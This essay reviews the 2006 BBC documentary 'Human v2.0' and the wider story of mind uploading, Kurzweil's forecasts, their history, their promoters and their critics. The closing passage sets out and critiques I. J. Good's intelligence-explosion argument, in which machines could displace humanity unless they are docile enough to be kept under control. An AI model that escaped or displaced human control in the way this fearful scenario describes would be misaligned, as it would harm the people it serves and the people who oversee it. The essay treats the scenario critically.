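# Human v2.0: the popular story of mind uploading and ultra-intelligent machines, its promoters and its critics

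## The 2006 film "Human v2.0" and the futurist writing behind it

Human v2.0 is a label for a future human being who has merged with computers, or whom computers have replaced. It borrows the way software companies number their releases, so people today count as version 1.0. The label reached a national television audience on 24 October 2006, when BBC Two showed a fifty-minute documentary of that name in *Horizon*, the BBC's long-running science series. The story behind the film was already old, and it still circulates in books, films, podcasts and company announcements. In this story, computers will soon equal the human brain. The hopeful version has people copying their minds into machines and living indefinitely, while in the fearful version machines cleverer than people displace or destroy them.

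James Van Der Pool wrote and produced the film, *Horizon, Human v2.0*. According to the summary that libraries print for it, forecasters expect computer intelligence to equal the power of the human brain by 2029, and scientists disagree sharply about what this will bring. Some look forward to downloading their minds onto computers, while others fear "ultra intelligent machines". The summary's last line is that they all agree "the creation of this new type of human is inevitable". This is the inevitability framing, which presents a possible future as certain and leaves people only the question of how to adapt. The claim does not quite fit the disagreement, because someone who expects machines to wipe out humanity does not expect a new type of human. The two sides can agree only on the vaguer claim that computers will match the brain and nobody will stop them.

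Mind uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer so that it runs there. Popular accounts, including the film's publicity, often call this "downloading". Its advocates propose to do it through whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal workings as well as its outward behaviour. A chatbot that imitates a dead relative's writing would not qualify, because it copies only the behaviour. An emulation would probably have to start from a connectome, a map of all the connections between a brain's nerve cells. Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. An ultra-intelligent machine far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Most people now say "superintelligence".

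Parity, the moment when computers equal the human brain, can mean equal computing power or equal ability, and the film's publicity did not distinguish the two. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and author who became the best-known teller of the hopeful version, had distinguished them a year earlier. In *Human 2.0*, a New Scientist article, Kurzweil (2005) estimated that simulating a brain's functions takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010 and $1,000 to buy it by 2020. Matching human intelligence also required the right software, and his date for having both was the end of the 2020s. The 2029 in the film's publicity is therefore a date for parity of ability, although the phrase "the power of the human brain" suggests hardware.

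"Singularity" is the least consistently used term. In general it means the point after which machine intelligence changes human life beyond prediction. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* describes technology accelerating "off the map" at that point, and mentions both machine superintelligence and human minds amplified by computers. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Singularity*, called it a merger of human and machine intelligence. Four years later he described it as a time when technological change becomes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he dated it to 2045. In the University of Auckland library's summary of the BBC film, however, the Singularity is the moment of parity in 2029, sixteen years before Kurzweil's date.

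### The film and its critics

The catalogue of the Wellcome Collection, a museum and library in London, gives the fullest list of what viewers saw in the BBC's *Human version 2.0* (2006). John Chapin had enabled a computer to control a live rat. Miguel Nicolelis was trying to move a mechanical arm with signals recorded from electrodes in a monkey's brain. Philip Kennedy had linked a computer to the brain of Eric Ramsey, a teenager left "locked in" by a car accident, and hoped to make the computer speak his thoughts. The physicist Seth Lloyd was trying to translate the sounds of atoms. Van Der Pool presented Kurzweil as the optimist and Hugo de Garis, a designer of neural networks who foresees war over godlike machines, as the pessimist. The film also told the story of the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people with bombs in a campaign against industrial technology.

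These experiments carried signals between nerve tissue and machines, but none of them copied a mind or any part of one. The film's argument works only if the viewer takes them as early steps towards something quite different.

Andrew Orlowski's *BBC abandons science*, published in the week of the broadcast by The Register, a British technology news site, is a savage review. He called the forecasters cranks, likened the programme to a recruiting film for a cult, and pointed out that Kurzweil, whose claims "went unchallenged", part-owned a company that sold longevity pills. He also objected that the programme used "mind" and "brain" interchangeably and then treated the brain as a deterministic computer. Once a viewer has accepted both steps, uploading looks like moving a file. But a mind, as the word is ordinarily understood, includes experience and values as well as circuitry, and it is disputed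 whether copying the circuitry would also copy these. He found the same confusion where the narrator presented maps of a monkey's neural activity during a game as proof that computers could "read thoughts".

Orlowski's other main complaint was about the choice of speakers. Van Der Pool used neither Roger Penrose, the mathematical physicist who argues that consciousness is not a computation, nor Mary Midgley, a philosopher who had written at length against scientists' stories of salvation, though both were available. For balance the film had de Garis, who Orlowski said "fundamentally supported their shaky proposition" and merely thought it was bad news. I think this is the review's best point, and it explains how the library summary could report unanimity. The two camps on screen disagreed about whether to welcome the future, but hardly at all about whether it was coming. Orlowski also noted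 that Kaczynski's 34,000-word manifesto never mentions the Singularity or the fusion of biology with technology.

Some of the review holds up less well. The narrator said that computers were doubling in power every year, and Orlowski replied that Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, had only observed transistor counts doubling every 18 months. Moore's original 1965 article described a yearly doubling of the components on a chip, and in 1975 he revised the pace to every two years. Orlowski was right that transistor counts do not measure what a computer can do. He also argued that software was getting worse faster than hardware was getting better, so the Singularity was receding. The progress of language models in the 2020s counts against that forecast.

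Orlowski was asking for people who doubted that merging biology and technology was possible, and the cataloguer of the Wellcome entry names none. The cataloguer wrote that many of the experts in the film "remain sceptical and fearful" about biology and technology becoming too fused, which is a doubt about whether the merger is wise.

Not everyone thought the film promoted Kurzweil. An anonymous blogger sympathetic to transhumanism, in *Human, Version 2.0 (BBC film)* (2008), recommended it as an accessible introduction but thought it gave far too much time to Kaczynski. The blogger wrote that eerie music and passages from his manifesto led into the interviews and made the scientists look "ridiculously naive", and that recurring shots of children in a forest hinted that life would be better without the technology. Orlowski took the same children for sinister superhumans. The blogger was also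 surprised by a section on the interest of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in enhancement. On the BBC's website, viewers could vote for the predictions of Kurzweil or those of de Garis, which illustrates Orlowski's complaint.

### From Henry Adams to Vernor Vinge

The idea that progress is accelerating towards some limit is older than the electronic computer. The American historian Henry Adams tried to calculate the rate in *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904. He measured progress by the useful power the world got from coal, which had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower to cross the Atlantic, and halving that figure for each earlier decade gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. Extending the trend forward,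 he predicted that every American who lived into the year 2000 would know how to control "unlimited power" and would be "a sort of God" compared with earlier people. De Garis used almost the same word for his machines a century later.

Adams's curve and tone are both familiar from later futurist writing. In a book about steam and radium, he already presented acceleration as inevitable. He wrote that a law of acceleration as definite as any law of mechanics would not relax to suit human convenience, and that resistance to it was "futile and fatal".

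Five years later, in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, which he signed on 1 January 1909, Adams tried to calculate when thought would reach its limit. He divided the history of thought into phases and supposed that thought in each phase moves at the square of its speed in the one before, so that each phase lasts, in years, the square root of the previous phase's length. He put the Mechanical Phase, the age of Galileo and Newton, at 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. By his rule, the Religious Phase before it lasted 300 squared, or 90,000 years. The Electric Phase after it would last about seventeen and a half years, to 1917, and an Ethereal Phase about four more, which would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". Adams allowed that a physicist might want the Mechanical Phase to run a century longer, to 2000. The Electric Phase would then last twenty years and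 the Ethereal Phase about four and a half, which would put the limit in about 2025.

He suggested that beyond the limit, thought might settle into a long stationary period, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as the change "of the worm to the butterfly".

The historian Walter Russell Mead revives the 2025 date in the Hudson Institute's *Our Singular Century*, where he credits Adams with foreseeing a break around that year and remarks that ChatGPT arrived a few years before the predicted date. The coincidence is less impressive than it is made out to be, because 2025 was Adams's fallback and his main date was 1921. A more serious problem is that his method has no fixed answer, since the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. If the 300 years are counted as thirty decades, the Electric Phase lasts about 55 years instead of seventeen,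 and if they are counted as three centuries, it lasts 173. Adams, however, offered the whole scheme as an illustration and invited physicists to put in better values.

Adams did not imagine a thinking machine or anything like a transfer of minds. J. D. Bernal, the British crystallographer, came closer in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). He imagined surgeons removing the living brain, housing it in a cylinder with mechanical senses and limbs, and wiring several brains together into one compound mind. Futurists sometimes cite the book as the first account of uploading, but it doesn't quite describe that, because nothing is copied. The brain itself survives, at least until a remote last stage in which humanity might dissolve into something like light. Copied minds appeared in science fiction in the 1950s, once readers knew what a computer memory was. In Frederik Pohl's story "The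 Tunnel under the World" (1955), the dead inhabitants of a town live on as copies in tiny robots, and in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a city's computer stores its citizens' minds between lives.

The word "singularity" entered the story in an obituary of John von Neumann, a founder of computer science, by his friend the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958, *John von Neumann*). Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress, he wrote, seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as people know them could not continue. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it settles towards no value at all. Later writers credit the remark to von Neumann, but Ulam was paraphrasing a conversation that "centered on" the theme,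 and he did not say which of them chose the word. The passage does not mention intelligent machines. A page later, Ulam wrote that von Neumann's political forecasts before and during the Second World War had been remarkably good, but that after the war von Neumann had wrongly expected another calamity almost at once.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking, brought machines into the story. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which many writers date to 1965, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good supplied the mechanism that Adams's curve had lacked, an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines. In this account, one invention would be enough to set off the acceleration, without coal or any general law of history.

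Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, connected Good's machine to "singularity", the word Ulam had reported. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* quotes the passage, which appeared in the magazine Omni in January 1983. Vinge wrote that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. This worried him partly as a writer, because a writer cannot realistically extrapolate to an interstellar future if the world stops being intelligible before then. In his list of publications, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The term in its modern sense therefore began as a claim about the limits of prediction, though people have since attached many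 detailed forecasts to it.

Ten years later Vinge presented the idea to engineers at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored in March 1993. The abstract of his paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which The Decoder's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) reprints, predicts the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years" and the end of the human era shortly after. Vinge was pessimistic about whether anyone could avoid this. He saw several routes to superhuman intelligence, including computers that wake up and people linked so closely to computers that the pair counts as superhuman. Both hopeful and fearful versions of the story could therefore draw on his work. In *Technological Singularity*, the version he published in a magazine that winter, Vinge (1993) wrote that von Neumann, one of his sources, seemed to have had ordinary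 progress in mind and not the creation of a superhuman intellect.

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children* in 1988, between Vinge's two pieces. Its most famous passage describes a robot surgeon that moves a patient's mind into a computer piece by piece. Novelists had long written about stored minds, but Moravec treated the transfer as an engineering proposal. He set it beside charts of growing computer power, which put uploading on a timetable for the first time.

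### Kurzweil's books and the origin of the label

Kurzweil took over this material and became its chief populariser over more than thirty years. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) surveyed artificial intelligence and made forecasts. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) added the law of accelerating returns, his claim that technology as a whole improves exponentially because each technology builds on the last. The Christian Science Monitor's review of the 1999 book, *Mapping the pace of artificial intelligence*, notes that Kurzweil describes the construction of artificial humans as inevitable. The BBC's publicity used the same word seven years later.

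*The Debate Continues* (2003), a blog post by an admirer, quotes a passage from the same book that helps explain how one forecast can be both a promise and a threat. Before the next century is over, Kurzweil wrote, human beings will no longer be the most intelligent entities on the planet. Then he took it back, because whether it is true "depends on how we define human". If a person who thinks mostly in hardware still counts as human, humanity has advanced; if not, something has replaced it. No experiment could decide between these descriptions, and much of the disagreement between the two camps in the film depends on which one a person finds natural.

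*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) set the date of the singularity at 2045 and contained, by Kurzweil's count, more than forty graphs. It followed *Fantastic Voyage*, a book of health advice written with the physician Terry Grossman for readers who wanted to live until the technology was ready. *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview with the business writer Tom Peters, lists *Fantastic Voyage* among the earlier titles. *How to Create a Mind* (2012) proposed a theory of how the cortex works, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept the dates of 2029 and 2045.

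Kurzweil's 2005 New Scientist article shows how the law produces its startling numbers. He assumes that the rate of technical innovation doubles every decade. If the 1990s count as ten years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, then the 1980s count as five years, the 1970s as two and a half, and the whole twentieth century as just under twenty. On the same basis, the 2000s count as twenty years, the 2010s as forty and the 2090s as more than ten thousand. The twenty-first century comes to about 20,000 years of progress, a thousand times the twentieth, and Kurzweil gives the same totals. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the assumption that innovation has a measurable rate that doubles on schedule, as Adams's argument from coal did.

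The forecast for computers in the same article is less consistent. Kurzweil wrote that information technology doubles in power "every year or so", that $1,000 then bought about 10⁹ calculations per second, and that it would buy 10¹⁶ by 2020, his date for hardware parity. That is a ten-millionfold rise in fifteen years, but fifteen yearly doublings give a rise of only about 33,000-fold, which is some 300 times too small. He added that growth itself speeds up, so that a billionfold improvement takes only a quarter of a century, but even that pace falls short by a factor of about forty.

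The label itself very probably comes from Kurzweil as well, though nothing proves that the BBC took it from him. Kurzweil (2003), in *Human Body Version 2.0*, an essay he prepared for a conference that Time magazine held that February, applies software numbering to the body. The essay is mostly about digestion and blood. Kurzweil predicts that nanobots, robots the size of a blood cell, will deliver nutrients and carry away waste, so that people can eat purely for pleasure. Artificial red cells, designed by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, will let a person hold their breath for four hours. The body will lose the heart, then the lungs, kidneys, liver and most of the gut, keeping only the skeleton, skin, sex organs, mouth, upper oesophagus and brain from version 1.0. The brain changes last, when nonbiological intelligence merges with the biological kind, which Kurzweil dates to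 2030. The New Scientist article repeated the scheme in shorter form under the title "Human 2.0" in September 2005, thirteen months before the broadcast. That is the closest earlier use, and the film's makers, who interviewed Kurzweil, could hardly have missed it. But version numbers were fashionable at the time, as in "Web 2.0", and a television producer could have thought of using one independently.

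If Van Der Pool did borrow the name, he changed what it stood for. The 2005 article describes machines moving into the body and brain, but doesn't describe copying a mind out of them. Kurzweil also expected version 2.0 to arrive gradually, "one benign step at a time", rather than at a particular moment. He thought most people would keep their old digestive systems until version 2.1 or 2.2 was out.

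## The hopeful version: minds copied into computers and indefinite life

The hopeful version requires transferring the mind itself, a step that Kurzweil's version 2.0 left out. Hans Moravec wrote the best-known account of how this might happen. In *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) took it for granted that machines would overtake people, and he worried less about death than about missing what came next. A long life would lose much of its point, he wrote, if people spent it hearing ultra-intelligent machines describe their discoveries in "baby-talk". He thought genetic engineering would not help enough, because an improved brain would still consist of slow neurons, and that moving a brain into a robot's body would leave its intelligence as limited as before.

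He thought computers would become fast enough to match the human brain. Programs that pick out edges and movement in television pictures need about a billion instructions per second to match a human retina. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and got ten trillion instructions per second. If the trend in computer prices continued, supercomputers would reach that speed around 2010 and personal computers around 2030. The compromise could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and Kurzweil's later estimate was a thousand times higher.

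### Moravec's surgeon

The patient is awake, with only the skull numbed, and lies beside a computer that could run a human mind but has no program. A robot surgeon lays a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the first few millimetres and record the pulses that pass between the neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a general understanding of how brains work to write a program that models this layer of tissue. It then runs the program on the computer with the same inputs as the tissue and adjusts the program until their outputs match almost perfectly.

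The patient then gets a button. While they hold it down, electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the tissue and pass the program's signals to the neighbouring neurons. Moravec expects the patient to feel no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts out the tissue, which no longer affects anything, and moves a fraction of a millimetre deeper to the next layer. In the end the skull is empty and the mind is running on the computer, though the patient has never lost consciousness. The surgeon lifts out the hand, and the old body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of darkness, the patient wakes in a new body in the style and colour they chose.

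The story divides one frightening step into many small ones. Surgeons already give deaf people cochlear implants, which do part of the inner ear's work, and nobody thinks the patient has become someone else. If replacing one thin layer of brain leaves the person intact, and replacing the next layer does too, it is hard to say at which layer the person died. An opponent has to name one, or else deny that a computer could do the work of any layer. The button adds less than it seems to, because the surgeon has tuned the program to produce the same outputs as the tissue. The patient would report no difference, whatever had happened to their experience.

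Roger Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books, called the scene one of the book's "more horrific passages". He granted that Moravec's case might be reasonable to someone who already believes that a mind is a computation. But he thought scientists knew too little about what the parts of the brain do for such extrapolations to carry much weight.

The scale of the operation is another difficulty. Moravec retells the story in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, with the surgeon working on clumps of about 100 neurons at a time. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or some 860 million clumps. At one clump per second the operation would last 27 years, so the surgeon would have to handle about 10,000 clumps at once to finish in a day.

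Moravec offered gentler routes "for the squeamish". A machine could scan the whole brain at once and build the new person while the old one waits. Or a surgeon could cut the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain and route the signals through a computer, which would learn from them and take over as the brain fades with age. He also imagined a computer, worn like spectacles, that watches its owner for decades, learns to imitate them, and takes their place when they die. This last device is the closest to what people have built since, though it would not be an emulation.

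Robert Freitas, who later designed the artificial red cells in Kurzweil's version 2.0, had already quoted an early form of the operating-theatre scheme in *Xenology*, his 1979 book about extraterrestrial life.

### A person as a pattern

Someone whose mind has been copied into a new body may wonder whether they are the original person. Moravec and Kurzweil both answer that a person is a pattern, and that the matter carrying the pattern is replaceable. In *Who am I?*, Kurzweil (2002) wrote that the molecules in his body change within weeks, even those inside neurons that last a lifetime, so he cannot be the matter he is made of. He argued that the arrangement persists, as a stream keeps its shape around a rock while the water rushes through. He exaggerated the turnover, since the DNA in a neuron stays there for life, but his argument needs only most of the matter to change.

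Moravec called this view "pattern identity". The opposing view, which he called "body identity", holds that a person lasts only as long as their particular body does. He compared a person to a message such as the sentence "I am not jelly", which is the same message in every copy of a book and disappears only when no copies are left and nobody remembers it. By the same reasoning, a person dies only when the last copy of them is erased.

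This makes backups possible. A technician can store the program that runs the mind on tape and, if an accident destroys the machine, load it into another one. The person loses only what has happened since the last backup. Two copies that run at the same time will drift apart, and Moravec thought that killing one of them after a year would be murder, while killing one at the first instant would destroy nobody. He regarded the fear of death in someone with a recent backup as a leftover from evolution. Kurzweil was less confident. In the same 2002 essay, he admitted that a copy made while he slept would share his pattern but not be him, and he left the puzzle unsolved.

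Supporters think mind uploading is humane because it could prevent the losses that death causes. Roughly 60 million people die every year, and each death destroys knowledge and affection that exist nowhere else. On this view, people accept the loss because they have never been able to prevent it, and often call death natural to console themselves. Nobody objects when a doctor postpones death by curing an infection, so supporters ask why anyone should object to a treatment that postpones it for longer. A copy, they argue, would still know its friends and its trade after the body had failed. Moravec also wanted to save the minds of other species, and thought that whales and elephants probably carry hard-won information that people would be foolish to lose.

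For Kurzweil the argument is personal. His father, Fredric, was a conductor who fled Austria in 1938 and died of a heart attack in 1970, at 57, when his son was 22. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil spent some time after college thinking about how to bring the dead back to life. He kept his father's papers, and the family eventually used them to build a chatbot that answered questions with sentences Fredric had written. Kurzweil's daughter Amy, a cartoonist, describes the chatbot in her graphic memoir *Artificial* (2023).

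PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* quotes Kurzweil as saying in a 2024 interview that using the chatbot was "a little bit like talking to him". The magazine's writer took this to mean that it was not like his father. The chatbot falls far short by the standard of the pattern view, because Fredric's pattern was in his brain and vanished with it, and many different minds could have written the same letters. Kurzweil has talked of adding his father's DNA and the memories of people who knew him, which would reduce the guesswork but not eliminate it. Such a replica may comfort a son, but it does not benefit his dead father.

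### Living long enough

Kurzweil was 78 in 2026 and would be 97 in 2045. His plan therefore has stages, which he and Grossman called bridges. Each is meant to keep a person alive until the next is ready.

The first stage relies on today's medicine. Kurzweil takes about 80 pills a day. In a talk quoted in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his recent appearances, he credits the drug Repatha with lowering his LDL cholesterol to 10 and describes the external artificial pancreas he wears for diabetes. He took the cholesterol figures to show that he has no plaque in his arteries, but a blood test measures what is in the blood now, not any plaque that may have built up over seventy years. If the regimen fails, he has arranged for a company to freeze his body, which he calls "Plan D".

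The second stage is longevity escape velocity, the point at which a year of research adds at least a year to a person's remaining life. In Science Friday's interview *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil said that medical progress already gives back about four months for each year a person lives, and that this gain is growing exponentially. To reach twelve months in 2032, the gain would have to double roughly every five years. At that rate, a person would use up only about three years of remaining life between 2024 and 2032, which explains why a man in his late seventies can expect to reach escape velocity.

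The weak points in Kurzweil's argument are the four months and the doubling. American life expectancy at birth was 78.9 years in 2014 and 78.4 in 2023. The demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel found in 2002 that life expectancy in the longest-lived countries had risen by about three months a year for 160 years. That is close to Kurzweil's figure, but the rise was linear, and much of it came from fewer children dying.

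Kurzweil expects computers to speed up progress against ageing. The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* quotes him predicting trials on "simulated humans" by 2030, after which computers could run through every possible treatment. He told Science Friday that this had already happened with Moderna's Covid vaccine, which he said the company had settled on in two days using simulated trials. Moderna did design the vaccine in about two days, in January 2020, but testing took much longer. The company tested it on some 30,000 volunteers, and American regulators authorised it in December. Testing drugs against ageing would be slower still, because researchers can trust a simulated human only after checking its forecasts against real people, who take decades to age.

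Gefen (2026), in *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'*, reports that most of this research is still in cells, animals or preliminary human studies, and often aims at particular diseases. He also points out that Kurzweil's claim is narrow, since people would still die in accidents, disasters and epidemics, but not of ageing. In his 2024 book Kurzweil goes further, suggesting that the first person to live to 1,000 may already be alive, as Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) notes with some scepticism. To live that long on average, people would need a yearly risk of death of one in a thousand, roughly that of an American in their mid-twenties now. Curing ageing would keep the risk that low, but living even longer would require a backup of the mind. The same review mentions Kurzweil's idea of restoring someone into a newly made body after a fatal accident.

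The last stage is the merger of brain and computer. MIT's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) describes a lecture at his old university in which Kurzweil said that molecule-sized robots will enter the brain through the capillaries in the 2030s and connect it to the cloud. He expects the merger to be complete by 2045, with intelligence expanded a millionfold, and *The Singularity is Nearer* defines the Singularity as this event. Unlike Moravec's procedure, Kurzweil's removes nothing from the brain. It adds layers of artificial neurons until the natural ones do only a tiny share of the thinking, and the artificial share is software, which a computer can save.

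In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a company working towards something like this. Subsense (2026) announced that he would guide the long-term development of its brain-computer interface, and quoted his 2003 remark that nanobots would be better than surgical implants. In *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, Oreskovic (2026) explains that the user inhales charged nanoparticles through the nose, and a cap with magnetic coils steers them to stimulate neurons or read their activity. The company has raised $27 million and tested parts of the system on mice, but the cap on show was a non-working mock-up. Even a finished version would only carry signals, like the experiments in the BBC film.

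As of 2026, Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029, longevity escape velocity in 2032 and the Singularity in 2045. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, a software company's summary of a podcast interview, quotes him on human-level AI. He thinks that in 2027 or 2028 some people will be convinced it has arrived, and that by 2029 everyone will be. His standard is high, since he requires expertise across thousands of fields. His date for escape velocity is less settled. In 2024 he gave a range from 2029 to 2035, and around 2010 he usually put it about fifteen years ahead.

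Kurzweil has kept the same date for the Singularity since 2005 but has changed how he describes it. On the podcast he described it as a thousandfold gain in intelligence within the next ten years, which is earlier and smaller than the version he gave at MIT. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* he called 2045 the point "where we no longer have control of AI", which sounds more like the fearful version. By November 2026 he was again presenting the merger as a continuation of all human history. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) he says that people created these machines, that doing so expands who they are, and that such expansion is "the definition of humans". In the same article, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that people who enhance themselves too far may end their own lives without knowing it.

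### The promoters and their interests

Kurzweil stands to gain from the story in several ways. He earns money from books about it. Google hired him in 2012 and employs him as a principal researcher and "AI Visionary" while it builds the AI whose arrival he forecasts. He is also chief AI officer of Beyond Imagination, a robotics firm he co-founded. The supplement business that Orlowski complained about in 2006 was Ray & Terry's Longevity Products, which sold the kinds of pills Kurzweil and Grossman recommended in their health books.

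Peter Diamandis, an American entrepreneur who founded the XPRIZE competitions, is Kurzweil's closest ally. In *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, an early 2026 issue of the newsletter Metatrends, Diamandis calls Kurzweil his mentor and says they built Singularity University together, with Kurzweil as chancellor and himself as chairman. Singularity University sells courses, mostly to executives, and is not a university in the usual sense. Diamandis also introduced Kurzweil to Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. In the newsletter he writes that the 2029 forecast now "sounds inevitable" and that the only real questions are about how to prepare. He also advertises an afternoon with Kurzweil at MIT, open to anyone who buys 100 copies of Diamandis's new book. Diamandis presents the podcast *Moonshots*, on which Kurzweil is a guest, and co-founded Fountain Life, a chain of longevity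 clinics. His praise is on the cover of Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer*.

Martine Rothblatt, founder of the drug company United Therapeutics, similarly combines the roles. Kurzweil sits on her company's board and thanks her in his 2024 book for their "longtime collaborations". When he told Science Friday that he was involved with a firm making artificial kidneys, he probably meant hers. Her Terasem organisation invites people to store "mindfiles" of their photographs, writings and opinions for a future revival, and commissioned a talking robot head modelled on her wife, Bina. She also helped to produce Kurzweil's film of *The Singularity Is Near*. Barry Ptolemy, an admirer of Kurzweil, directed the better-known documentary about him, *Transcendent Man* (2009), which gives some time to critics.

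Dmitry Itskov, a Russian media entrepreneur, founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011 to make people immortal through a series of "avatars". He planned a thought-controlled robot body by 2020, one that could house a living brain by 2025, and one with an artificial brain to which a personality could be transferred by 2035. No surgeon has yet put a human brain into a robot. Kurzweil, Diamandis and Rothblatt spoke at his New York congress in 2013. Ten years after *Human v2.0*, the BBC's *Horizon* made a film about him called *The Immortalist*.

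The companies that want to preserve or emulate brains are mostly small. Nectome, an American start-up, attracted attention in 2018 with a method of embalming the brain that would kill the customer but might preserve the brain's connections well enough to be scanned later. The company took $10,000 deposits for a waiting list, which included Sam Altman, who later became famous as head of OpenAI. Another start-up, Eon Systems, announced in 2026 that it had emulated a fruit fly.

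To a large extent, then, the people who run these companies also present the story, and they sit on each other's boards and endorse each other's books. But Time, Fortune, MIT and Science Friday also present it and have nothing obvious to gain from the forecasts, though much of their coverage consists of Kurzweil talking. Time's 2011 cover story, recalled in Time's *Ray Kurzweil*, went further than he does, with a headline that named 2045 as the year man becomes immortal. When Science Friday's presenter put a similar idea to him, he replied that it was "not exactly what I'm saying". Commercial interest is a reason to check the claims, but it doesn't mean that nobody believes them; Kurzweil, for one, takes the pills himself.

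### Tedium and injustice

The best-known objection to living indefinitely is that it would be unbearable. The British philosopher Bernard Williams made it in "The Makropulos Case", a 1973 essay named after a play by Karel Čapek. The play's heroine, Elina Makropulos, has taken an elixir that has kept her at 42 for three centuries. Everything that could matter to a woman of her character has already happened to her, and she has become so bored and cold that she refuses another dose and dies.

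Williams thought death was bad because it defeats what he called categorical desires, such as the wish to finish a book or see a child grow up, which give people a reason to stay alive in the first place. But he argued that a person with a fixed character must eventually exhaust these desires, leaving only repetition. If the character changes enough to supply new desires forever, it is no longer clear that the person who began the life has any stake in how it continues.

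Moravec had considered boredom, though in a mind that runs a thousand times faster than before and has hours to fill while a cup falls to the floor. His remedy was to edit the program so that boredom sets in later than it does in even the most extreme intellectuals. Kurzweil agrees that a longer life would become dull without a larger mind to enjoy it, so his plan includes both. Both answers avoid the boredom of a fixed character by giving up that character. Moravec says so openly. He expects people to swap memories until they mostly remember other people's experiences, and the concepts of life, death and identity lose their present meaning. Williams feared almost exactly this, and it is hard to reconcile with the promise that you personally will survive.

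The philosopher John Martin Fischer offered a better defence of indefinite life in 1994. Some pleasures, such as the satisfaction of having climbed a particular mountain, are used up once a person has had them, but food, music, sex and friendship can be enjoyed again and again by a person who spaces them out. Elina may also have been miserable in good part because she was the only one of her kind and everyone she loved grew old without her. An uploaded person would have company. If life did become tedious, the person could end it, as she did, provided that nobody else held a copy. Williams may be right about eternal life, but his argument gives no reason to stop living at 80.

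Critics say indefinite life would be unjust because the rich would buy centuries of life while the poor went on dying at the usual age. Kurzweil's standard reply is that new technologies, like mobile phones, are expensive only while they work badly and are cheap by the time they work well. Medicine follows this pattern less reliably than electronics. The maker of Repatha, the drug he credits with protecting his heart, cut its American list price by 60 per cent in 2018, three years after launch, but it still cost $5,850 a year. The British philosopher John Harris has a stronger answer, which does not depend on prices. He argues that hospitals perform kidney transplants although there are too few kidneys for everyone, and nobody thinks it would be fairer to let all the patients die.

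Harris's argument covers who would get the treatment, but not what long-lived people would keep. Professorships, land, fortunes and dictatorships now change hands partly because their holders die. If the holders stopped dying, other people would need term limits and taxes to obtain any of these, and a dictator would be unlikely to accept either.

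## The fearful version: machines that displace humanity

People who tell the hopeful version expect machines that outthink humans to either merge with them or work for them. The fearful version is almost the same story without that expectation. Both rely on the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described in the 1960s, and Good was an optimist at first.

### Good's argument

Good made the argument in one short paragraph, which contains five steps:

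1. An ultra-intelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultra-intelligent machine could therefore design even better machines. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultra-intelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.
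5. This conclusion holds only if the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

By Good's definition, the machine is better than any one engineer at designing machines. But thousands of engineers design a modern chip, and a machine could beat each of them without beating all of them together. Running many copies of it might close that gap. "Unquestionably" is also too strong, because the explosion depends on how fast the improvements run out, and Good gives no reason in his paragraph to expect steady gains. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 20 per cent better, and each later gain is half the size of the one before. The gains then never add up to more than 40 per cent. If every generation instead improves on the last by 20 per cent, the tenth successor is about six times as good as the original and the hundredth about 80 million times as good.

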